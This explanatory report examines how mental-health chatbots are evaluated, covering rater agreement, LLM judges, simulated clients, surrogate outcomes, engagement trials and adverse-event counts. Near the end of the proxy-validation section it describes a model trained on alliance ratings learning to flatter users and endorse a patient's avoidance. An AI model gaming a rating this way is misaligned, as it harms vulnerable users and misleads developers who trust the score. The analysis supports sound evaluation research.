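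This design is much stronger than comparing forum posts because real people talked to both the AI and the therapists. But the human group seems to have been very small. Emora Health, a provider of children's mental health care, reports six therapists and 26 sessions, though its article credits the paper to the wrong authors, so the figures need checking. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that 74.3% of AI sessions scored above the top 10% of human sessions. If there were 26 human sessions, the top 10% would be two or three sessions, perhaps all by the same therapist.

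The scale may also favour Limbic's design. Limbic's software leads every conversation through agenda setting, problem formulation, an intervention and a close, and the scale gives points for setting an agenda and using the time well. A therapist who abandons the agenda because the client mentions a bereavement might lose points for a good decision. The therapists also had to work by text, which many may rarely do. Limbic's summary of the study omits how long the sessions lasted and how closely the clinicians agreed.

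The randomised part of the study measured the quality of sessions, so it cannot show whether anyone's depression improved. For symptoms, Rollwage and colleagues examined 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Of those with the most exposure to the clinical software, 51.7% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But users were not randomly assigned to different levels of exposure. Because the software is most active during structured exercises and least active during open conversation, the high-exposure users were largely people who did more exercises, and they may have been more motivated or less ill. Some users were also seeing a human therapist in the National Health Service. According to the press release, Limbic's own team led the study, and the company has a financial interest in the result.

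### A chatbot's sessions against 18 studies of therapists

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, a Danish-led study by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, obtained a less favorable result with the same kind of scale. In the study, 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one CBT session with a chatbot. The sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

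Thirty of the 65 sessions reached the threshold of 40. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The difference favoured the therapists, with an effect size of 0.30 (P = .020). The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy, but it had trouble identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting its techniques to the person, weaknesses that a rating of warmth alone would not have shown.

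The result depends on which human studies the chatbot is compared with. The chatbot scored 0.08 standard deviations below therapists in the six studies that Herbener and colleagues judged to be of high quality, which was not a significant difference, and 0.52 above therapists in five studies of medium quality. Therapists in the remaining studies must have scored far above the chatbot to produce its overall deficit. These large differences suggest that research teams apply the scale inconsistently, so a score of 40 in one study may not be equivalent to a 40 in another.

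The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale made for audio and video recordings on text. The human therapists in the earlier studies also had different clients, possibly with more severe problems. Herbener told Dolan that "good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness". He also warned that existing scales may miss a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the client says.

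Having many raters does not make up for having few sessions. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) reported that human therapists "excelled over the chatbot" in a study of 75 professionals and trainees, who all read the same two transcripts, one from a therapist and one from an AI. The study can show fairly precisely which transcript these raters preferred, but a different therapist or conversation might have reversed the result.

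### How closely raters agree

If two clinicians give the same reply very different scores, the score reflects the clinician as much as the reply. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. In CounselBench it was 0.82 for overall quality, so the experts disagreed 18% as much as expected by chance. It was lowest for toxicity, at 0.72.

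Agreement was far lower in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where Japanese-language AI counsellors talked to clients played by a language model. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts, was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert on four of the five scales. Roughly three quarters of the variation therefore came from the raters, for example because some were stricter than others.

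Averaging several experts helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each transcript had eight to ten raters. Averaging nine raters' scores raises reliability from between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single rater to between 0.69 and 0.76, which is usable for comparing systems. A developer who asks one clinician to approve a chatbot's transcripts gets far less reliable information.

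Both statistics depend on how much the material varies, so the contrast between the two studies doesn't mean that the American experts were better judges. CounselBench's raters saw four answers to the same question, some clearly better than others. If all the AI counsellors perform about equally well, most of the variation in their ratings is disagreement among raters.

Some disagreement is also inherent in the subject. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes that psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they can examine. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual, kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Clinicians who read an isolated reply have less information, and they may disagree about what makes a reply good because they belong to different schools of therapy.

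Agreement between raters also varies with the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) but much less on how much it endorsed the user (0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64). Endorsement is more dangerous than soothing for the socially anxious patient who left the party early.

Safety judgments in CounselBench were similarly unstable. Li and colleagues divided their experts into four groups by time spent on the task and compared the groups' ratings of the same 460 answers. Average ratings of overall quality ranged only from 3.29 to 3.36, but the share of answers flagged for medical advice ranged from 7% to 20%, with the highest share in the slowest group. The paper reports no alpha for medical advice, so its high agreement figures do not cover one of its main safety measures.

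Researchers can train raters, or discard inconsistent ratings afterwards. *From "Help" to Helpful* discarded inconsistent ratings of six-word subject lines for counselling emails, keeping 1,233 of 2,277 assessments. Discarding ratings because they disagree makes agreement look better but does not make the remaining ratings more correct. Raters can also agree but all be wrong, for example if they all prefer longer replies.

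### Language models as judges

Developers would like to use language models in place of clinicians because a model can score thousands of replies overnight. Li and colleagues had nine models rate the same answers as their experts, using the same criteria. Most of the models gave higher scores than the experts did, and often gave perfect or near-perfect marks for factual consistency. All nine gave every source of answers the lowest possible toxicity score, even where experts had flagged harmful content. When asked to pick out problem sentences, most models found none of the toxic or incorrect ones that at least two experts had flagged.

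Li and colleagues also stress that every LLM judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 on overall quality, while the experts ranked it below. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the experts' scores for the two models were nearly the same (3.26 and 3.28). The safety problems that the judges missed are more serious.

In a second test, the judges decided whether a reply contained one specific fault, such as recommending medication. The most accurate judge matched the experts 74% of the time. A judge that never flagged a fault would have done about as well, because the experts found the fault in only about 26% of replies, going by the average of the paper's failure rates. The best F1 score, which does not reward a judge for never flagging a fault, was 0.50. A judge with that score might find half of the faulty replies and be wrong in half of its warnings.

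LLM judges do better on some tasks. In *What Users Cannot See*, two LLM judges had agreement scores of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts on soothing, reframing and endorsing. These describe a reply's style, which may be easier to recognise than a clinical error. In CounselBench, only GPT-5's rankings were close to the experts'. Newer models may therefore be better judges, but GPT-5's F1 score for finding specific faults was only 0.49.

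In the Japanese study, the LLM judges' explanations often cited a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning as strengths, even when the conversation had little emotional depth. The experts criticised the same counsellors for being directive and for reflecting feelings only superficially. Of the four LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 raised the experts' concerns most consistently. A chatbot trained to score well with a judge that gives high ratings to tidy plans will produce more of them, whether or not they help clients.

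Some benchmarks also include human replies that a language model has reworded. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) includes material from 260 sessions with human therapists. ChatGPT-4 had rewritten this material in a standard form, so a judge who rates the human replies is partly rating ChatGPT's phrasing.

### Why a simulated client cannot recover

Scoring a full session requires someone to play the client. *CARE-Bench* (2025), a Chinese benchmark unrelated to the Hebrew and Arabic system CARE, uses a language model for this role. The client profiles are based on real counselling cases, and professional counsellors wrote principles for how each client should behave. The benchmark rates the AI counsellor on scales for the therapeutic relationship, empathic understanding and counselling skills. The AI counsellor has to deal with the effects of its own earlier replies, which a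 similarity test does not require.

But a simulated client has no depression to treat. Suppose a model plays a woman who scores 15 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and after ten simulated sessions it fills in the questionnaire again and scores 8. The lower score is a likely continuation of a story about therapy, because patients in such stories often improve, and it doesn't mean that anyone has slept better or returned to work. A different instruction could make the same client recover after one session or never. Randomising a thousand simulated clients would not help, because the trial would still estimate only how the counsellor affects the model's text.

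Simulated clients also tend to be too easy to counsel. Experts in the Japanese study rated the simulated clients 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive. The clients showed so little resistance that the experts could hardly judge how the counsellors handled arguments against change, and the reliability of a single rating on that scale was only 0.03. Human patients may be less cooperative, for example by skipping the homework and then saying that it went fine. Principles supplied by counsellors can make a simulated client more stubborn, but someone has to anticipate each difficulty.

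### Finding unsafe replies before patients see them

Ratings are most useful for rejecting bad chatbots. A clinician can tell without a control group that a reply encouraging self-harm is unacceptable, and the developer can then fix the problem before anyone in distress receives such a reply. Low session scores can serve the same purpose. Herbener's chatbot fell short of the competence threshold in 35 sessions, which is a reason to improve it before offering it to patients with severe depression.

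Researchers can also provoke faults deliberately for raters to check, which would be unethical with patients. For CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 questions to provoke six kinds of failure that their colleagues had seen in earlier answers. Nine models answered the questions, and five other professionals checked the 1,080 replies. GPT-5 recommended specific medication in 47% of its replies to the questions meant to provoke this, while GPT-4 never did. GPT-5 was also among the least judgmental models, so a developer who looked only at tone could have missed the problem.

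These percentages are failure rates under provocation, so they do not estimate how often ordinary users would get such replies. They also depend on what the raters count as a failure. GPT-5 had the highest rate in the test, 85%, for suggesting therapy techniques, which professionals consider risky without an individual assessment. A therapy chatbot is supposed to suggest such techniques, so its developers would need a different rule, perhaps one based on whether the technique suits the client.

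*K-Bench* (2026) had six clinicians rate high-risk mental health conversations. They were trained on the scoring rules and calibrated against one another, which should reduce the kind of disagreement seen in CounselBench's medical advice flags. Kivira Health, which employs some of the authors, paid for the benchmark's software, so independent clinicians should check the ratings before a health service relies on them.

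## When a proxy measure can stand in for patient outcomes

The claim that a higher-rated chatbot will help patients more is a prediction that needs checking against patients' symptoms. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of outcomes that take longer to observe, such as strokes or deaths.

Some surrogates have failed badly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

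### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions, known as Prentice's criteria:

1. The treatment changes the true outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
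3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. If a chatbot helps people partly by getting them to bed at regular hours, a questionnaire about how well they get on with the chatbot will miss some of the benefit.

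Most of the evidence for proxies in therapy concerns only the third condition. Researchers find that patients with higher scores improve more. Readers can be wrong to infer from this that raising the scores would help, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 people with depression use a chatbot. The half who became depressed recently rate their alliance with the chatbot at 4 out of 5 and improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9. The other half, who have been depressed for years, rate it at 3 and improve by 2 points. The developer then rewrites the replies to sound warmer and gives the new version to another 100 people with the same mix of recent and long-standing depression.

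| | Old version: rating | Old version: PHQ-9 improvement | New version: rating | New version: PHQ-9 improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent depression (50 people) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Long-standing depression (50 people) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

With either version, one more rating point goes with 4 more points of improvement, and across all 200 people the correlation between rating and improvement is 0.71. A developer who relied on this would expect the new version to add 4 points of improvement, but it adds none. How long people have been depressed affects both their ratings and their recovery, but warmer wording changes only the ratings. The ratings fail the fourth criterion because, among people who gave a rating of 4, those with the old version improved by 6 points and those with the new one by 2.

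The developer needs a correlation across trials instead of across patients. For each randomised trial, researchers calculate the between-group effect on the proxy and the between-group effect on symptoms, and then fit a line through the trials:

effect on symptoms = a + b × effect on proxy + error

If the trials lie close to the line, a new trial's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on symptoms. The invented comparison is a single point on this graph, with the proxy up by 1 and symptoms unchanged.

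### Competence and adherence

Adherence is how closely a therapist follows the treatment manual, and competence is how skilfully they deliver the treatment. The scale on which Limbic's system outscored human therapists measures competence. If such scores are a good surrogate for patient outcomes, human therapists who score higher should at least have patients who improve more.

Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled studies of whether therapists' adherence and competence are related to patient outcomes. The average effects of both were "very close to zero" (quoted in Miller, 2010). They concluded that neither may play much of a role in symptom change, but warned that the averages should be interpreted cautiously because results differed so much between studies.

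Later results are mixed. According to *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, meta-analyses covering several types of therapy have found correlations between competence and outcome of 0.03 to 0.07, which were not significant, and of 0.17. A meta-analysis limited to CBT found 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so competence accounted for between well under 1% and about 14% of the variation in outcome. For adherence, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis of therapy for children and adolescents that found an effect size of 0.096, or less than 1% of the variation.

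The low figures may partly reflect poor measurement, as Muse (2013) notes. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome measure)

Suppose one expert's competence rating has a reliability of 0.25, within the range the Japanese study found for most of its scales, and the symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85. The square root of their product is 0.46. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.07 by 0.46 implies a true correlation of about 0.15, which is still small but about twice the observed value.

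Therapists in trials may also be too similar in skill for the trials to detect its effect on outcomes. Research teams tend to select and train them, and may exclude those who fall below a threshold. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, although the most competent tenth of therapists had better results and the least competent tenth the worst. Chatbots probably vary more than trained therapists do, since a bad one can ignore what the user has just written, so a very low competence score may be a real warning. But the human studies give little reason to expect that a chatbot scoring 50 out of 66 will help patients more than a therapist scoring 42.

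Patients also influence the ratings. A patient who has done her therapy homework and talks openly makes a session look skilful, and she would probably have improved more anyway. A therapist may follow the manual more closely when a patient is getting worse, which would hide a benefit of adherence. Some researchers ask therapists to role-play sessions with a standardised patient, so that differences between patients cannot affect the ratings.

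For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from Rollwage and colleagues' analysis of 19,674 conversations from users of Limbic's app. Greater exposure to the clinical software was associated with both higher quality scores and more recoveries, but that doesn't establish that the users whose conversations scored higher were the ones who recovered.

### Alliance

Alliance, the patient's bond and agreement with the therapist, has stronger evidence behind it. *Psychotherapy Works* summarises a 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, which covered 295 studies and more than 30,000 courses of therapy. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% interval 0.256 to 0.299), so alliance accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The interval is narrow, so there is little doubt that patients who report a better alliance tend to do better.

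Some evidence also suggests that the alliance contributes to the improvement. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average have somewhat better results. This comparison is closer to what a developer needs, though some therapists may see easier patients. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* adds that instrumental variable analyses support the link. These analyses require a variable that changes the alliance and affects recovery only through it, and researchers can rarely be sure they have found one.

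Studies of apps and online programmes have had less consistent results. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes one study in which patients' alliance ratings at six weeks predicted outcome in face-to-face therapy but not in blended treatment, which combines therapy with an online programme. Another study found a significant correlation between alliance and outcome in blended treatment but not in face-to-face therapy.

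The largest analysis of LLM counsellors comes from the Kai trial with Israeli students. Shoshani and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regression equations together. Researchers decide beforehand which variables in the model may influence which. Students whose alliance ratings were one standard deviation higher had symptom scores about 0.58 standard deviations lower and engagement 0.31 standard deviations higher.

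The association between alliance and improvement is strong, about twice the correlation in human therapy. But, as ReachMD points out, it comes from the chatbot group alone. Everyone in the analysis had the same chatbot, Kai, so randomisation did not affect who felt close to it. Students who were already feeling better may have credited Kai, and sociable or hopeful students may have rated Kai highly and also recovered faster. The direction of each arrow in the model is an assumption, and a good fit does not prove it right.

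In the Stockholm trial of AI and human feedback, Hlynsson and colleagues used the order of events to address part of this problem. They averaged patients' weekly ratings over weeks 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 8, and fitted a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of both:

later social anxiety = 0.98 × earlier social anxiety − 0.11 × earlier alliance

later alliance = 0.85 × earlier alliance + 0.03 × earlier social anxiety

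(Both equations also have a constant.) Of two patients with the same earlier SPIN score, the one with an alliance score 10 points higher would be expected to score about 1.1 points lower on the SPIN in the next phase. The coefficient was only just significant (P = .037). The path from anxiety to later alliance was not significant, and its estimate was slightly positive. If feeling better improves the alliance, that estimate should be negative, so this is some evidence against the idea that the alliance merely follows improvement.

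The analysis does not rule out other causes of both the patients' ratings of the feedback and their later anxiety. A patient with more free time may complete more exposure exercises, value the feedback on them and have less anxiety a month later. Hlynsson and colleagues tried a version of the model that separates stable differences between patients from changes within each patient, but had too little data to fit it. The analysis covers only the 86 people with complete ratings, out of 176 who received feedback. The researchers call it exploratory and acknowledge that the result would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

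The trial might have been a better test if randomisation had changed the alliance, but neither the true author of the feedback nor the stated one had a detectable effect on it. The confidence interval for the effect of an AI label extends to a drop of about 2.9 points in the alliance score. Even if the coefficient of 0.11 were causal, a drop that size would raise the next phase's SPIN score by only about 0.3 points.

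Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer in which a rule-based chatbot, Lumy, coaches users weekly. Users rated the working alliance in week 4 and reported their anxiety and depression in week 10. After adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and expectations, the correlation between the alliance ratings and later symptoms was −0.18, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.00. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the remaining variation, though the paper reports about 5%.

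Of the parts of the alliance, users rated their bond with Lumy highest, at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and agreement on tasks lowest, at 2.8. But the bond had the weakest correlation with later distress (−0.10, not significant), compared with −0.20 for tasks and −0.19 for goals. Many users rated the bond close to the maximum, which limits how strongly the ratings could correlate with distress. Still, a developer who makes a chatbot more likeable may be improving the part of the alliance that matters least for reducing distress.

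Schläpfer and colleagues adjusted for distress at the start but not in week 4, when users rated the alliance. Someone who had already improved by then could have rated the app more highly and still been better in week 10. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes an earlier study of an internet programme for depression that did adjust for early symptom change, and the correlation remained significant. The CanRelax analysis also leaves out 160 of 277 users because they did not provide enough follow-up data.

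People who dislike a chatbot tend to leave, so average ratings from those who remain can be misleading. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of Clare, an LLM counsellor that people can phone or text. Early on, users rated their alliance with Clare at 3.76 out of 5, above the 3.45 that the researchers count as high. To be included in the four-week analysis, users had to keep using Clare and answer the questionnaire. Only 53 of 348 active users met these criteria, and only 21 did at eight weeks. The study had no control group, and the researchers state that the changes they observed cannot be attributed to Clare.

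To test whether alliance with a chatbot improves outcomes, researchers would have to vary it through random assignment. They could give some users a warmer version of the program and others a plainer one, confirm that the alliance ratings differ, and then compare symptoms. The warmer version might still help for reasons other than the alliance, so they would need to test several different ways of strengthening the alliance.

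### Engagement

Engagement is easier to change than alliance, and two large trials have changed it through random assignment. A patient who never opens an app cannot benefit from it, so more use should help up to a point, but an increase in use may not be evidence of a benefit.

In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,187 Japanese adults, most with mild symptoms, to an online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. The course had six weekly sessions, each with a video and an exercise in questioning negative thoughts. In the AI version, an animated character offered sympathy and advice in response to what the user wrote. Without the AI, the character made neutral remarks such as "Uh-huh". Users did not know which version they had. The AI was a text-analysis module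 trained on 28,718 records from earlier users, a much simpler system than an LLM counsellor.

The feedback kept more people doing the weekly exercise. By the sixth week, slightly over 40% of the AI group did it, compared with about 30% of the other group. So and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.23 for the interaction between group and week, which means that the AI group's odds of taking part, relative to the other group's, rose by 23% each week.

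Depression scores did not show a matching benefit. At the end of the course, the AI group averaged 7.90 on the PHQ-9 and the group without AI averaged 7.75. Three months later, the averages were 7.37 and 7.17. Both differences slightly favour the course without AI, but neither is significant. Neither version of the course did significantly better than the waiting list.

The extra participation may have been too small to affect the average. In the AI group, 47.5% of people attended at least three sessions, compared with 39.8% in the other group. Even if attending half the course improved a person's PHQ-9 score by 5 points, which is a generous assumption, the extra 7.7% of people attending would improve the group's average by only about 0.4 points (0.077 × 5). The trial's comparisons with the waiting list had margins of error of nearly 0.7 points, so it could easily have missed a difference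 that small. The results are therefore compatible with the exercises helping the people who do them, but they also show that a highly significant increase in participation (P < .001) can occur without a detectable change in depression.

So and colleagues report a more favourable result among people who attended at least three sessions. Three months after the course, the share scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 was 15 percentage points lower in the AI group than on the waiting list (P = .046). This comparison is no longer randomised, because it leaves out people who gave up on the course but keeps everyone on the waiting list with at least mild symptoms. Immediately after the course, by contrast, only the group using the version without AI did better than the waiting list. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

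In the same study, people who received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of doing the exercise every week afterwards. But the program could respond only after users had written something, so the figure may mostly reflect that people who do the first exercise are likely to do the next ones.

Engagement rose much more in the second trial. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomised 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic Care, an app with an LLM counsellor, or to a digital workbook. Limbic makes the app and employs several of the researchers. Both groups could choose a course on worry, low mood or sleep, with the same content in either format. The researchers paid participants for answering questionnaires but not for using the materials.

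| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.67 | 2.68 |

App users spent nearly four times as long on the material, but their symptoms fell no further than the other group's. The confidence intervals for the weekly difference in improvement, multiplied over six weeks, exclude a gap of even 1 point between the groups on either questionnaire. Unlike the trial by So and colleagues, this one would probably have detected a benefit large enough for patients to notice.

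Minutes may be a poor measure of how much therapy someone has received. Reading is quicker than covering the same content in conversation, so 16 minutes with a workbook could include more CBT than 16 minutes with a chatbot. McFadyen and colleagues had planned to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but they used time instead because they could not track individual pages of the workbook. They also could not measure use of printed copies, which 10% of the workbook group had made. Even an hour over six weeks is far less than a normal course of therapy. Without an untreated group, the trial cannot show whether either format helped.

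The trial also provides a real example of the problem in the invented alliance example. Within each group, the half who used their materials longest improved faster than the rest, by about 0.15 points a week on the GAD-7 and 0.14 on the PHQ-9, or nearly 1 point over six weeks. McFadyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the materials had an effect beyond regression to the mean. But people chose how much to use them, and those who were recovering may have found it easier to continue. When the researchers increased use by randomisation, symptoms did not improve any faster.

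They also found that app users who completed more "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and recommends an exercise, had larger reductions in anxiety, though not in depression. The sessions may have reduced anxiety, or the people who chose to use them may have differed from those who didn't. Randomly assigning users to the app with or without guided sessions would help settle the question.

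Earlier data on Limbic Care had looked more promising. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* describes an observational study of 244 patients in group CBT in the National Health Service. Medical Device Network reports that those who used the app attended 42% more sessions and had a 25% higher recovery rate than those with standard care alone. McFadyen and colleagues chose their trial's sample size using similar data on 240 patients, in which those who had logged in to the app improved by 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than those who never had. That advantage did not appear in the randomised trial. The app could still work better alongside a therapist than alone, but patients who install an app and attend therapy may also be the ones who would have recovered without it.

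In the much smaller ChatMind trial, too, more people completed all their sessions with ChatGPT than with the therapy chatbot, but the two groups' depression scores were almost the same. Developers can use engagement data to find out where people give up. On the evidence so far, an increase in engagement caused by a new design does not predict fewer symptoms.

### Similarity scores and LLM judges

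Little is known about whether similarity scores and LLM judges' ratings even correlate with outcomes across patients. The tests of CARE, coTherapist and CounselBench scored only text and did not analyze patients' symptoms. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review of language models in mental health care, found that 37 of 55 papers studied technical feasibility. Only four assessed effects on treatment or related outcomes, and two of those included patients with a diagnosis.

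One line of research connects a language model's scores to outcomes in human therapy. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, a model rated how much psychological distance from their problems clients showed in messages to their therapists. Earlier researchers had counted words and found that more distanced language predicts better clinical outcomes. The model's ratings reproduced and slightly improved on that result, but a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent results.

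This result is encouraging for using language models as measuring instruments, but the model scored clients' words, not the quality of therapists' replies. The correlation is also across patients, so a chatbot could persuade users to write about themselves in a more detached way without making them less depressed, just as warmer wording raised the ratings in the invented example.

Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing data. The November 2026 meta-analysis included 20 randomised trials of generative AI, and some of the trial teams presumably kept the conversations. An LLM judge could score each user's first few sessions, and researchers could check whether the scores predict that user's symptoms weeks later, after adjusting for symptoms at the start and at the time of the scored sessions. A strong correlation would justify the more expensive test across trials, while one near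 zero would be a reason to doubt the judge.

### How many trials would validate a proxy

Testing whether a proxy can stand in for patient outcomes requires trials in which both groups have a value for the proxy and those values differ. Most waiting-list trials can't be used for this, because people who are waiting have no chatbot to rate and no replies to score. Useful trials compare a chatbot with another chatbot, a human therapist, or an earlier version of itself. They should include changes that lower the proxy as well as changes that raise it, and researchers should measure the proxy early and symptoms later.

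The number of trials determines how precisely researchers can estimate the correlation between the two effects. Suppose they observe a correlation of 0.9, so that the effect on the proxy accounts for 81% of the variation in the effect on symptoms. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n trials, and then to convert the ends of the interval back.

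| Number of trials | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

A proxy can be tested by checking, across trials, how closely treatment effects on the proxy correlate with effects on patient outcomes. Five trials would tell us almost nothing about that correlation, and ten would be too few to distinguish an excellent proxy from a mediocre one. About 30 would establish that the correlation is at least 0.8. For engagement, only a few trials so far can be used in this comparison.

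These figures assume that each trial measures both effects exactly, so the real requirement is higher. Small trials add random error, which usually weakens the correlation. The error can also create a false correlation, because the same patients supply both measures. If one group happens to include more people who are about to recover, its alliance ratings and its symptoms may both look better.

A company with many users could run the test as one large experiment by randomly assigning people to 30 versions of its chatbot. Suppose the versions' true effects on the PHQ-9 have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 5. With 200 users per version, each version's average score would have a standard error of 0.35 points, and the expected correlation between even a perfect proxy and the measured effects would be only about 0.82. Raising that correlation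 to 0.95 would take about 900 users per version, or 27,000 in total, all of whom would have to answer the questionnaire at the end.

A validated proxy might also stop predicting patient outcomes once developers train their models to maximise it. In the 30 versions, a high alliance rating might come from useful exercises and honest feedback, but a model rewarded for high ratings could learn to flatter users. For example, agreeing with a socially anxious patient that she was right to leave the party would probably raise her rating. Developers would therefore need to collect symptom scores from some randomly assigned users each time they change how they train the model.

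## Measuring harm

Even when researchers measure symptoms directly, the average change may not show that some people got worse. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users improve by 3 points on the PHQ-9 and the other 10 get worse by 7. The average improvement is 2 points, the same as if everyone had improved by 2.

Some harms may not show up in symptom scores. A chatbot can miss signs that a user is suicidal. Only one of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a user's total can fall because she is sleeping and eating better while those thoughts become more frequent. Users can also come to depend on a chatbot and withdraw from other people, or feel slightly better and put off treatment they still need. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have no questions about either problem. Users who were upset by a chatbot may also stop answering questionnaires.

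### What staff caught in the Therabot trial

Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

The 106 people assigned to Therabot sent about 27,000 messages. If the chatbot answered each one, the 13 replies that needed correcting were roughly one in 2,000. The share of people who received such a reply could be much higher, about one in eight if each reply went to a different person.

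The 15 safety interventions do not mean that Therabot harmed 15 people. Depressed people often have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and telling Therabot about them may have brought help sooner. The waiting-list group has no comparable count, because its members had no Therabot conversations for staff to read.

When a Therabot user was in crisis, the chatbot continued the conversation and offered help while the app displayed an alert button, and a member of the care team called or texted the user, according to Crisis Now. According to Dartmouth, the app also prompted users to call 911 or a crisis line. Awesome Capital reports that the researchers and clinicians reviewed all of the chatbot's replies and contacted participants about inappropriate ones.

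*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 pilot study of another chatbot, reports that the Therabot trial "noted no adverse events". That may be correct under a narrow definition, but the citation omits the 28 times staff had to act.

### How trials record adverse events

An adverse event is any harmful change in a participant's health during a trial, whatever the cause. Serious adverse events include those that lead to death or a hospital stay. ReachMD reports that the Kai trial had no serious adverse events. Four of the 336 Kai users and five of the 331 students in group therapy had minor, temporary increases in distress, and nobody left the trial because of an adverse event.

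These counts leave out most of the students who got worse. Average anxiety in the therapy groups rose by 1.18 points on the GAD-7, more than five students could have caused even if each had gone from the lowest possible score to the highest. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how many got worse. If scores before and after treatment correlated at 0.6 and the changes followed a bell curve, about one in nine Kai users and more than a quarter of the students in group therapy got worse by at least 4 points. Much of this worsening would be ordinary fluctuation or the effect of the war, but these shares are far higher than the 1 to 2% recorded as adverse events.

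Kai also alerts a human support team, available 24 hours a day, when it detects signs of acute distress, according to Reichman University's press release. Shoshani and colleagues add that the software gives users the number of a local crisis line, and that clinicians review flagged conversations in real time and can contact the user. They do not report in their July paper how many conversations the software flagged, how often clinicians stepped in, or how many users in danger the software missed.

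In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of a generative chatbot, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required contacting the user. In the London trial of Wysa, Meinert and colleagues found no adverse events in patients' notes, but those notes include only contacts with crisis services and what patients chose to mention. Four Wysa users triggered the app's escalation process, one of them with suicidal language.

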